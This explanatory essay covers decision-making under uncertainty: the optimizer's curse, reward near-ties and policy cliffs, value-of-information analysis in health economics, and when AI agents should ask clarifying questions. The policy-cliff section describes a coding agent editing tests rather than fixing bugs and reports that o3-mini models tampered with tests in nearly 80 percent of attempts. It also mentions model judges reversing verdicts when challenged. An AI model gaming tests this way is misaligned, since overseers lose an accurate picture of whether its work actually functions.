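If two options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the option with the higher error will appear better. On average, its value is overestimated by 0.56σ and the other option's is underestimated by the same amount, so the apparent lead averages 1.13σ although the true lead is zero.

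With three options the effect is larger. The 2006 article understated how long it persists as the options move apart, because of an error in a simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave new figures. At a gap of 1 the average overestimate is 0.54, where the article had 0.22. Gaps and overestimates are in standard deviations of the error:

| True gap between each option and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
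|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the treat-or-wait example the errors are not independent, because both expected losses depend on the same p, but the curse still applies. Suppose the right figure is 0.20 and the physician's reports scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the report is too high, the physician treats and calculates an expected loss a little below 0.80. When it is too low, the physician waits and calculates an expected loss well below 0.80, since the loss from waiting changes four times as fast with p. Over many reports, the calculated expected loss of the chosen action averages 0.70.

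*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner from picking the wrong option. At a true tie, neither option is wrong, but a clinic that budgets for a loss of 0.70 will still be disappointed because that estimate is too optimistic.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose similar treatments usually score about 5. Treatment A has an estimate of 10, noisy enough to move halfway to 5, which gives 7.5. Treatment B has a more precise estimate of 9, which moves only a tenth of the way and gives 8.6, so B now ranks above A. If both estimates were equally noisy, A would still lead, but by less.

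The correction doesn't remove error caused by a model having the wrong shape. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with no random error, in which the benefit of a treatment peaks at an intermediate dose and the fitted model doesn't allow for that. If the peak is at half the maximum dose, the dose chosen using the model has an estimated benefit of 75 percent of the best achievable, but its actual benefit is zero.

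### Many near ties in a row

A mistake that does almost no harm once may add up if a procedure repeats it. Self-improving software is a good test of this because it repeatedly compares versions that barely differ. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, score the rewrites on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it beats the current version.

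Repeated choices between nearly tied options can steadily lower accuracy. Suppose a program keeps rewriting an instruction and accepts each rewrite that scores better on a handful of fresh questions. If every rewrite is one percentage point worse than the instruction it would replace, and the score has a typical error of eight points, a rewrite will look better 45 percent of the time. Accuracy then falls by an average of 0.45 points per round, or nine points in 20 rounds, even though every accepted rewrite showed a measured gain.

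The conditions for this seemed to hold in experiments with Qwen models, most of them small. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39 percent of further rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. In a preregistered study, the final score on the questions used for selection exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

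The steady decline appeared in exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. This may be because these programs, unlike the one in the proof, reuse the same questions in every round. A version accepted because of a lucky score keeps that score, so later rewrites have trouble beating it. The near ties therefore distorted the reported progress a lot but did less harm to actual performance. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

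### Policy cliffs

In a sequential problem, each action affects which choices come next, so one reversal can change everything after it. Xu (2025) analyses this in *The Policy Cliff* for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to take actions that earn a high reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The optimal policy earns the highest total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay.

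Suppose a coding agent can make a program pass its tests either by fixing the program or by editing the tests, and both plans earn a total reward of 1. A bonus of 0.001 for short solutions might lead the agent to edit the tests. Its reward would barely change, but it would open different files and leave the bug in place.

Xu proves three things about such problems:

- The value of acting optimally changes smoothly. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of any action followed by the best continuation changes by at most ε/(1 − γ).
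- The optimal policy also changes smoothly if there is exactly one best action in every situation, and this remains true for all nearby rewards.
- If a finite number of actions, at least two, tie for best in some situation, a policy that picks one of them jumps under some arbitrarily small change in reward.

The jump in the last result requires an exact tie, and the proof guarantees a different action only in the tied situation. Whether the rest of the agent's behaviour changes depends on where that action leads. In long tasks, though, small reward errors can also reverse choices that are only nearly tied. By the first result, a reward error of ε can't reverse a choice whose margin is larger than 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 200ε, so in the worst case an error of 0.0005 in the reward at each step could remove a margin of 0.10.

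A policy that randomises evenly among tied actions is still discontinuous, because the slightest change in reward can move two tied actions from 50 percent each to 100 percent and zero. *Entropy regularisation* restores continuity by adding a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by a temperature α, so that the policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α). Xu shows that a reward change of ε then shifts the probability of any action by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

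In the treat-or-wait example with α = 0.1, this rule treats 27 percent of patients at p = 0.18, 50 percent at 0.20 and 73 percent at 0.22. The other 27 percent at 0.22 get the worse action, an average loss of 0.027 per patient across everyone at that probability. A higher temperature makes the policy smoother but increases the loss. Developers more often penalise a model for departing from an earlier version of itself. Xu says this also helps to settle ties, in favour of whatever the earlier version tended to do.

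A jump between tied policies does not reduce the reward, so the mathematics alone is no objection to the near-tie argument. The jump becomes a problem when the reward leaves something out, such as whether the program works. Xu points to earlier experiments in which OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to tamper with tests when the grader checked only whether the tests passed. The rate of attempted tampering reached nearly 80 percent.

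Xu also trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly modifying the safety reward produced large differences on safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Training runs also differ by chance, so three models are too few to tell how much of the difference those changes caused. The theory covers only exactly optimal policies, and Xu acknowledges that it leaves out the noise in real training.

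### Reasons to care at a true tie

Suppose the true values are p = 0.20 and losses of 1 and 4, so neither action is better on average. The choice still determines who bears the loss. Among 100 such patients, treating everyone gives 80 a loss of 1, and waiting gives 20 a loss of 4.

If software treats some of these patients and not others because of how someone worded their notes, people with the same illness get different care for no reason anyone could give them. A physician could at least defend tossing a coin, since every patient would have the same chance. Differences in wording may instead leave the same group untreated every time, for example if p comes out lower whenever a patient describes symptoms in a second language.

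Near-ties are also easy to manipulate. A drug company that managed to raise every reported p by two points, perhaps by influencing the wording of a prompt, would sell the drug to every patient whose figure should have been between 0.18 and 0.20, but would gain no sales among patients at 0.05. Each of these added patients loses at most 0.10, so the harm per person stays small, as the near-tie argument predicts, but the company makes money from all of them. It might not need a subtle method, since model judges often reversed their verdicts when someone merely challenged them.

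The last reason is the shared error described earlier, in which one model makes the same choice for everybody. At an exact tie, this doesn't change the average loss, but it can make the total loss riskier. Suppose 10,000 patients all have the same disease risk, which is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30. The average risk is 0.20, at which the options are exactly tied.

| Policy | Total loss if the risk is 0.10 | Total loss if the risk is 0.30 | Average |
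|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Treat everyone | 9,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Treat half | 6,500 | 9,500 | 8,000 |

A health service that could not cope with a loss of 12,000 has good reason not to choose waiting for every patient. Physicians deciding separately would probably end up near the bottom row, but a single model with a slight lean towards waiting produces the top row, even though no one chose that risk.

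A defender of the near-tie argument can answer that unfairness, manipulation and the risk of a disastrous total are losses too, and that the options are no longer tied once an analyst who cares about these losses includes them in the calculation, as they should. That seems right in principle, but the physician in the example gave losses only for an unnecessary treatment and a missed illness. A program using only those two numbers will still calculate a margin of zero.

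## When is more information worth its cost?

Suppose the reported p of 0.22 in the treat-or-wait example has a typical error of 0.10. Learning the correct p before acting then saves 0.15 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. Health economists make the same comparison when advising a health service on whether to pay for another trial. Analysts used to ask mainly whether a decision might reverse, and many now also estimate how much health or money the reversal would be worth.

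### Drawing many sets of inputs

Doubilet, Begg and Weinstein (1985) described a practical way to vary every input of a medical decision at once, called *probabilistic sensitivity analysis*. It has four steps:

1. Give each probability and each value a distribution. Doubilet and colleagues set each one from two numbers, the best estimate and one end of its 95 percent range.
2. Draw one value at random from every distribution.
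3. Calculate how good each action is with those values, and record which is best.
4. Repeat many times.

The share of draws in which an action comes out best estimates the probability that it is best. If p is normally distributed with mean 0.22 and standard deviation 0.05, treating is best in about 66 percent of draws.

Health economists usually score the actions by *net health benefit*. They measure the health gained in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculated as the time a person lives multiplied by the value of their state of health, and subtract the health that the action's cost could have bought elsewhere. If a health service will pay £20,000 for a QALY, a treatment that adds 0.30 QALYs and costs £4,000 has a net health benefit of 0.30 − 4,000/20,000 = 0.10 QALYs.

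Groot Koerkamp (2009), in *Uncertainty in Medical Decision Making*, gives ten hypothetical draws for three treatments. Treatment B has the highest average net benefit, 0.056 QALYs, and is best in seven of the ten draws. These are the other three:

| Draw | A | B | C | Lost by choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 8 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

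Someone who knew which draw was true would avoid these losses, which total 0.13 QALYs over ten draws. That is an average of 0.013 QALYs per patient, or about five days in full health. A real analysis needs far more draws but uses the same arithmetic.

### Acceptability curves

How much a health service should pay for a QALY is debatable, so analysts often repeat the count for a range of amounts. A *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve* plots the share of draws in which a treatment is best against the amount paid per QALY. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support* assesses two heart-support devices used together for patients in shock after a heart attack. It gives the pair about a 20 percent chance of being cost-effective at €50,000 per QALY and a 73 percent chance at €100,000. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*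 calls these curves the field's most widely used method for analysing and presenting uncertainty.

The curve doesn't show the size of the difference between the treatments. A draw in which the new treatment is both cheaper and more effective counts as one win at every price, whether the patient gains a day or a year. Groot Koerkamp shows this with two cases. In one, the new treatment adds an average of 0.05 QALYs and costs €1,100 more. In the other, it adds 0.5 QALYs and costs €11,000 more, and the uncertainty is ten times as large. The two acceptability curves are identical, but learning the truth before choosing is worth 0.03 QALYs per patient in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

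The option with the highest curve does not always have the lowest expected loss. Suppose p has a 75 percent chance of being 0.18 and a 25 percent chance of being 0.34, so that its average is still 0.22. Waiting is best in three quarters of the draws, so its curve is higher, but treating has the lower expected loss because waiting does much worse than treating when p is 0.34.

### The cost of a reversal

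Suppose the physician doesn't know how common the disease is among patients with this chart and thinks p could be either of two values. In each row of the table, p averages 0.22, so a physician who has to act now should treat. Learning the true value helps only if it would lead the physician to wait instead.

| Possible values of p | Chance that waiting is better | Loss avoided by waiting in that case | Value of learning p |
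|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 or 0.27, equally likely | 50% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.19 or 0.25, equally likely | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.21 or 0.23, equally likely | 0% | none | 0 |
| 0.18 (75%) or 0.34 (25%) | 75% | 0.10 | 0.075 |

At p = 0.17, for example, the expected loss is 0.83 for treating and 0.68 for waiting. Learning that p is 0.17 therefore saves 0.15, and since p turns out to be 0.17 half the time, the information is worth 0.075. If the possible values are 0.19 and 0.25 instead, the chance of a reversal is the same but the information is worth a third as much. The reversal distance is two percentage points in every row.

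Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued that the measures analysts were using at the time could greatly overstate how sensitive a decision was. The measures reflected only how likely the decision was to change, although the accompanying change in payoff is often small. They reworked three published medical problems to compare these measures with the value of information. The threshold analyses that guideline committees use have the same limitation, since they show how much bias would change a recommendation but not how much health is at stake.

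*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) provides another reanalysis, of a 1987 study by Plante, Piccirillo and Sofferman that compared treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. Plante and colleagues varied one or two inputs at a time and concluded that the decision was quite sensitive to how much the combined treatment improved disease-free survival, and somewhat sensitive to four other inputs, including the risk of dying in surgery.

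Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain inputs distributions based on the ranges in the original article and ran the simulation. Learning all of them was worth 6.1 weeks, or 5.6 percent of the 108. But each of the five inputs the original analysis had flagged was worth less than 1.2 percent, or about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysis had not flagged. Felli and Hazen do not list it among the inputs the earlier team varied, so the team may have missed it because they did not test it, rather than because of their method.

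Felli and Hazen judged that most of these inputs mattered little, though they left the final judgment to the decision-maker. Their distributions were partly guesses, because they had to convert informal remarks about plausible ranges into probabilities.

### Perfect information, one input and a sample

Groot Koerkamp traces value-of-information analysis to work in the late 1950s, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed further in 1961. The formulas below use expected loss, following *Value of Information* by Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017). θ stands for all the uncertain inputs, and L(d, θ) is the loss from action *d* when the inputs are θ. E is the average over the distribution of the inputs, and min over *d* picks the action with the lowest loss.

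The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the expected reduction in loss from learning every uncertain input before acting:

EVPI = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E[min_d L(d, θ)]

The first term is the average loss of the best action on current evidence. The second is the average loss for someone who learns θ before choosing. When p is 0.17 or 0.27, the first term is 0.78 and the second is (0.68 + 0.73)/2 = 0.705, so the EVPI is again 0.075. No study of these inputs can be worth more than the EVPI, so a study that costs more is not worth running.

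Here θ includes p but not whether this particular patient is ill. A perfect test for the disease would be worth 0.78, because with it the physician would never choose the wrong action. If the physician learns only that p is exactly 0.27 and treats everyone, 73 of every 100 people treated will be healthy and won't need the drug.

The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the value of learning one input, φ, while the others remain uncertain:

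EVPPI(φ) = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_φ[min_d E(L(d, θ) | φ)]

The inner average is over the remaining inputs once φ is known, and the outer one is over the possible values of φ. Suppose again that p is 0.17 or 0.27 with equal chances, and that the loss from a missed illness is independently 3 or 5 with equal chances. Learning p alone is worth 0.075, learning the loss alone is worth 0.060, and learning both is worth 0.080. Learning both is worth less than the sum of the separate values because either piece of information often leads to the same change of plan.

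The opposite can also happen when two small errors reverse a decision only if they occur together. With p at 0.21 or 0.23 and the loss at 3.75 or 4.25, learning either one alone is worth nothing, but learning both is worth 0.0006. An analyst who checks each input separately would miss that value, although it is very small here.

Calculating the EVPPI by brute force requires a simulation inside a simulation, because each possible value of φ needs its own set of draws for the other inputs. Jackson and colleagues extend a shortcut that avoids this. The analyst runs one ordinary simulation and fits a smooth curve relating each action's loss to φ. The analyst then takes the lowest fitted loss at each draw and uses the average of these in place of the second term of the formula.

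Real studies give imperfect information. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the value of seeing data *y* from a study of a particular design:

EVSI(y) = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_y[min_d E(L(d, θ) | y)]

Suppose p is 0.17 or 0.27, and the clinic can look up past patients who had the same chart and whose diagnosis is now known. After each possible result, the physician uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the two values of p, and waits if the new average of p is below 0.20.

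| Past patients checked | Value of the sample |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.050 |
| No limit | 0.075 |

Five records are worthless because even if all five patients were healthy, the average of p would fall only to 0.204 and the physician would still treat. Evidence that can't change the decision has no value in this calculation.

The *expected net benefit of sampling* is the expected value of a study's information minus the study's cost. If checking each record costs the equivalent of 0.0005 units of loss and the result guides the care of one patient, 50 records are the best choice in the table, with a net benefit of about 0.007. The cost of checking 100 would cancel the entire gain. But if the result guides the care of 1,000 patients, 100 records are worth about 50 units of loss, compared with 32 for 50 records, and the additional cost is trivial.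 Health economists therefore multiply the value per patient by the number of future patients who could benefit.

### Adopting a treatment and paying for research

Health services have often required statistically significant evidence that a new treatment is better than the old one before adopting it. The health economist Karl Claxton challenged this in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). He argued that patients will receive some treatment while more evidence is gathered, so keeping the old one is also a choice with uncertain results. On current evidence, the treatment with the highest expected net benefit gives the best average outcome, and requiring significance favours the old treatment merely because it came first.

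In the treat-or-wait example, with a typical error of 0.05 in p, there is a 66 percent chance that treating is better. A clinic that required the conventional 95 percent would leave the patient untreated, adding 0.10 to the expected loss. For 10,000 patients whose charts all give the same p, the expected loss would increase by 1,000 units.

On this view, uncertainty affects a separate decision, whether to gather more evidence. A health service can adopt the new drug or keep the old one, and in either case it can choose whether to fund a trial of the new drug. *Economic evaluation*, a guide for readers of cost-effectiveness studies, similarly recommends using the average estimates to decide and the range of uncertainty to judge whether more information is needed, because failing to decide harms health and costs money.

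Groot Koerkamp notes that policy makers don't always behave this way. They tend to worry about a new treatment that has a small chance of being very harmful, and one study found that uncertainty considerably influenced NICE's decisions about which treatments to fund. Someone who dislikes risk can account for that in the losses, for example by making one very bad outcome count for more than several mildly bad ones with the same total. Even then, the choice depends on the size of the possible harm as well as the probability of being wrong.

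### When adopting now has a lasting cost

The two decisions can be made separately only if adopting a treatment doesn't affect the research or the option to withdraw the treatment later. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a year for ten years, all with the same p, which is equally likely to be 0.17 or 0.27. A one-year study would reveal which, at negligible cost. Treatment may also require equipment that costs the equivalent of 400 units of loss and can't be resold. The table gives the expected reduction in loss over ten years, compared with never treating anyone.

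| Policy | No equipment | Equipment costing 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, no study | 1,000 | 600 |
| Treat everyone while the study runs, then decide | 1,675 | 1,275 |
| Run the study first, then decide | 1,575 | 1,375 |

Without the equipment, the clinic should treat patients while the study runs, because withholding treatment for the first year lowers the expected value by 100. But physicians and patients may refuse to take part in a randomised trial once everyone can get the drug. If treating now makes the study impossible, the clinic must choose between treating now, with an expected value of 1,000, and running the study first, with an expected value of 1,575. It should run the study first, even though treating is better on current evidence.

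With the equipment, studying first is best even if the clinic could do both at once. Studying first gives the clinic an even chance of finding that it doesn't need to buy the equipment. That chance saves an expected 200, which is more than the 100 lost in the first year.

Delay also reduces the benefit of studying first. If the study took five years, studying first would gain only 875 without the equipment, less than treating everyone with no study. The patients who become ill before the results arrive bear that loss.

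None of this contradicts the principle of choosing by expected value, since the best policy in each column is still the one with the highest expected gain. The mistake is to compare treating with not treating and leave out the option of studying first. Claxton later worked on these exceptions. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, advised NICE on when to approve a treatment only for patients in research, and when to approve it for everyone on condition that research continues. They propose seven questions:

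1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
2. Does adopting it involve large costs that the health service can't recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Can the research take place once the treatment is approved?
5. Will other sources of uncertainty, such as future prices, resolve with time?
6. Do the benefits of the research exceed its costs?
7. Do the benefits of approving now exceed the costs?

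They conclude that expected cost-effectiveness is necessary for approval but not sufficient. So if a treatment could be restricted to research and the uncertainty matters, the price at which it just becomes cost-effective is too high for immediate approval. For a treatment that might be seriously harmful, even a price of zero may not be low enough. They also point out that NICE had no credible way to enforce approval conditions that required a manufacturer to do more research. Nobody considered it ethical or realistic to withdraw a treatment merely because a company had not run a study.

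*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies these questions to a less invasive repair for complex aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. The repair looked unlikely to be cost-effective in the UK, but that left open whether to reject it. Valuing a QALY at £20,000, perfect information was worth £11.2 million over ten years, and 92 percent of that came from two inputs about deaths during or soon after the operation. Studying those deaths could therefore be worth far more than studying the procedure's cost.

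### Current guidance

Since the mid-2000s, NICE has required probabilistic sensitivity analysis in the cost-effectiveness models it receives (Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, 2005, *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment*). NICE's current manual (2022, last updated in March 2026) includes procedures for reviewing medicines after a period of *managed access*, in which patients can receive a medicine while the health service collects more data on it. Managed access resembles approval on condition of research.

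A task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, issued two reports on value of information in 2020. The first, *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten, Knies and colleagues, 2020), explains the analysis to people who adopt treatments or fund research. The second, *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, covers how to compute the EVPI, EVPPI, EVSI and net benefit of sampling.

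Analysts in some fields still use these measures much less than the guidance might suggest. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found only three published analyses of these treatments. One concerned a cell therapy for childhood leukaemia in Ireland, where about six patients a year would benefit. Perfect information was worth €314,455 in the main analysis and €1,149,810 in one that varied the therapy's price. With so few patients, a large trial would be hard to justify for Ireland alone, however uncertain the decision.

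*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) extends the EVSI beyond randomised trials to studies that observe patients without assigning their treatment. Such studies can mislead, for instance when physicians give a drug mainly to sicker patients. The method calculates how large an observational study must be to match the value of an ideal randomised one.

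### The distributions are elicited too

Calculating the value of learning p requires an estimate of how uncertain p is. If no data exist, that estimate must also be elicited, and the result can depend heavily on it. At p = 0.22, an overconfident physician who reports a typical error of 0.02 when it is really 0.05 will value learning p at 0.008, about a seventh of the correct value of 0.058.

Experts can also be confident and disagree. Suppose one is certain that p is 0.10 and another that it is 0.34. Neither would see any value in learning p, because the first would wait and the second would treat regardless of what anyone else thought. But a physician who gives the two opinions equal weight has an average p of 0.22 and treats. If the first expert is right, treating adds 0.50 to the expected loss. The physician gives that a probability of one half, so finding out which expert is right is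 worth 0.25.

Iskandar (2026) argues in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that committing to one distribution makes such results look more precise than the evidence warrants. One remedy is to calculate the value under every distribution the evidence allows and report the lowest and highest results. If the lowest exceeds the cost of a study, the case for the study doesn't depend on which of these distributions the analyst picked. Iskandar proves that when the set consists of a finite list of distributions and all their weighted mixtures, the lowest value of perfect information always occurs at one of the listed distributions. The highest may occur at a mixture, as it does with the two experts, so an analyst who checks only the listed distributions can miss it.

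If the range of estimates for the information's value includes its cost, the recommendation to investigate is itself fragile. Suppose learning p costs 0.03. The physician should then investigate if the typical error is above about 0.034 and act at once if it is below, but few people could say whether their typical error is 0.03 or 0.04.

However, skipping the information by mistake can lose much more than gathering it by mistake. Gathering it unnecessarily loses at most its 0.03 cost, provided the delay does no harm. Skipping it loses 0.028 if the typical error is really 0.05, and 0.123 if it is 0.10.

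## Can AI agents tell which questions would change their decision?

A user who asks an AI agent to book a flight to London might not mention the budget, the departure time or whether a stopover is acceptable. The agent can guess these details or ask about them, but each question takes the user's time. Like a medical study, a question is worthwhile only if its value of information outweighs the time and effort it takes. To apply this rule, the agent has to work out before asking which answers would change what it does.

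### Scoring a question before asking it

*Value of Information* (2026), by Dong, Hu and colleagues, turns this rule into an algorithm. At each turn, the program takes six steps:

1. It asks a language model for the probability of each thing the user might want.
2. It calculates the expected utility of the best action given those probabilities.
3. The model proposes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
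4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible intent would reply, which gives the probability of each answer.
5. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation, asks the model for new probabilities, and finds the best action again.
6. It averages the resulting expected utilities over the answers, then subtracts the expected utility of acting now and the cost of asking.

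If any question has a positive score, the agent asks the highest-scoring one and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise, it acts.

In the treat-or-wait example, suppose the physician can ask whether a relative has had the illness. Sick patients say yes 60 percent of the time and healthy patients 30 percent. Starting from p = 0.22, a yes raises p to 0.36, so the physician treats, and a no lowers it to 0.14, so the physician waits. The expected loss is then 0.78 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.234 from treating healthy patients plus 0.22 × 0.40 × 4 = 0.352 from not treating sick ones. The total is 0.586, compared with 0.78 for treating without asking, so the question is worth 0.194.

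Now suppose that 25 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones would say yes to a different question. A yes moves p to 0.26, and a no moves it to 0.21. The answer is evidence about the illness, but the physician treats either way, so the question has no value for this decision.

### Results on four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the algorithm with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

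- guessing one of 100 animals, with a reward of 1 for the right answer
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, with a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user will prefer, given five earlier choices
- shopping online from a request with some details removed

They compared the algorithm with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. They tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold and kept the best, which favored those two alternatives because a developer would not normally know the best value in advance. The algorithm needs no such tuning, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

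The results were worse when questions were expensive. These are the net rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its net reward | Value-of-information algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
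| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

An agent that valued its questions correctly would do at least as well on average as one that never asked, because it could always choose to stop asking. The last row therefore suggests that the program overestimated the value of its questions.

### Switch points between doing nothing, asking and acting

Asking is a third option beside waiting and treating, so it has its own switch points. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that can stay silent, ask or act. In the simplest case, the switch points are the probabilities of the user needing help at which the agent's best option changes.

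Suppose asking the question about relatives adds 0.05 to the loss. Asking and following the answer then has an expected loss of 0.35 + 1.3p. This is lower than the loss from waiting (4p) when p is above 0.13, and lower than the loss from treating (1 − p) when p is below 0.28. The physician should wait below 0.13, ask between 0.13 and 0.28, and treat above 0.28. The 1980 rule for medical tests has the same form.

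The physician who reports 0.22 one day and 0.18 the next now asks the same question both times, so the error in p no longer reverses the recommendation. An error could still reverse it when p is near 0.13 or 0.28. If the question costs 0.15, the range of p in which it is worth asking narrows to between 0.17 and 0.24. If it costs more than 0.24, it is never worth asking.

Tang, Cao and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is not optimal in general, because the switch points also depend on how good the available action is and how much harm it could do. They add that an agent that stays silent can still step in later, which makes silence more valuable than a decision never to help.

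### Why a confidence threshold is a poor substitute

An agent can be unsure of facts that can't affect its choice. If a patient has one of two strains of an infection and the same drug cures both, a physician may have no reason to ask which strain it is, even if she is completely unsure. Many agents, however, keep asking questions until they are confident enough.

A threshold can also stop an agent from asking when it should. Suppose a perfect test for the disease in the treat-or-wait example carries a loss of 0.60, and a program orders it whenever the more likely diagnosis has a probability below 70 percent. At p = 0.50, the program orders the test, although treating without it has an expected loss of only 0.50. At p = 0.20, the patient is 80 percent likely to be healthy, so the program skips the test, although treating and waiting each have an expected loss of 0.80. The first mistake adds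 0.10 to the expected loss, and the second adds 0.20.

Dong and colleagues give an example of each mistake with a 90 percent threshold. In one animal game, the model had the right answer (an alpaca) after eight questions, when another question was worth no more than the 0.05 penalty for asking it. But the model was only 55 percent confident, so the threshold rule kept asking until question 17. In a medical case, the model was 90 percent confident in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, so the threshold rule stopped. The algorithm estimated that another question was worth 0.70, continued, and had the right diagnosis after 13 questions.

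*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control computers and robots, adds that the choice depends on whether the agent can undo its action. The same level of doubt may be acceptable before a reversible step but not before an irreversible one.

Another approach is to choose the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) applied this to a version of the game Battleship in which one player asks questions about hidden ships. This approach almost eliminated questions whose answers the player could already work out, which had made up 14.6 percent of GPT-4o's questions. But it would still favour asking about the strain of infection, because the answer removes a lot of uncertainty.

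### Asking first or acting and being corrected

An agent can also learn what a user wants by acting, if the user can correct its mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR, which compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now and possibly being corrected. REVOIR also penalizes long messages for the time users spend reading and writing them.

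The first test used factual questions with several possible meanings. With a small Llama model, REVOIR's answers scored up to 0.55 out of 1 for correctness after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. A version that tried only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine and scored slightly lower. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell to between two and four, while every other method's total rose.

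These gains are modest. The same Llama model scored 0.49 without asking any questions and 0.62 when it was given the correct answer. A method that generated 20 responses at each turn and followed the majority scored 0.56 with about as many questions as REVOIR, but used more computing power.

The second test was a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of this person's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

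Giving a model more time to reason did not help it judge when to ask questions. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at medium and higher reasoning effort, and its answers did not improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that models spend the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than deciding whether they need more information.

Both REVOIR and the earlier algorithm look only one question ahead, so they stop if no single question is worth its cost, even when two answers together would change the decision.

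### Ask2Decide

In these experiments, the agent usually had a short list of possible intents, but an agent planning deliveries or staff rotas may have hundreds of facts to ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents find the facts that matter to the decision.

The benchmark has 43 planning tasks in routing, scheduling, staffing and other areas. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and it can use optimisation software. An operator, either a person or a language model, has the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so asking about "any other constraints" reveals nothing. The agent is told that only its first plan counts.

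In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that deadline. The second fact is a *twin*, meaning that it sounds as important as the first but doesn't affect the decision. The benchmark contains 95 twins and 131 facts that change the best plan.

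### The regret label

An optimisation program calculates how much each hidden fact matters. A plan has a loss of 1 if nobody can carry it out. Otherwise its loss is the fraction by which its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact has to choose one plan for both possibilities, and the fact's *regret label* is the loss that the safest plan can still incur:

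Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

Suppose the shortest route is 100 km without a deadline and 120 km with one, because the 100 km route would finish too late. An agent risks a loss of 1 by picking the 100 km route, but at most 20/100 = 0.20 by picking the 120 km route, so the label is 0.20. If the 100 km route would meet the deadline, the label is 0.

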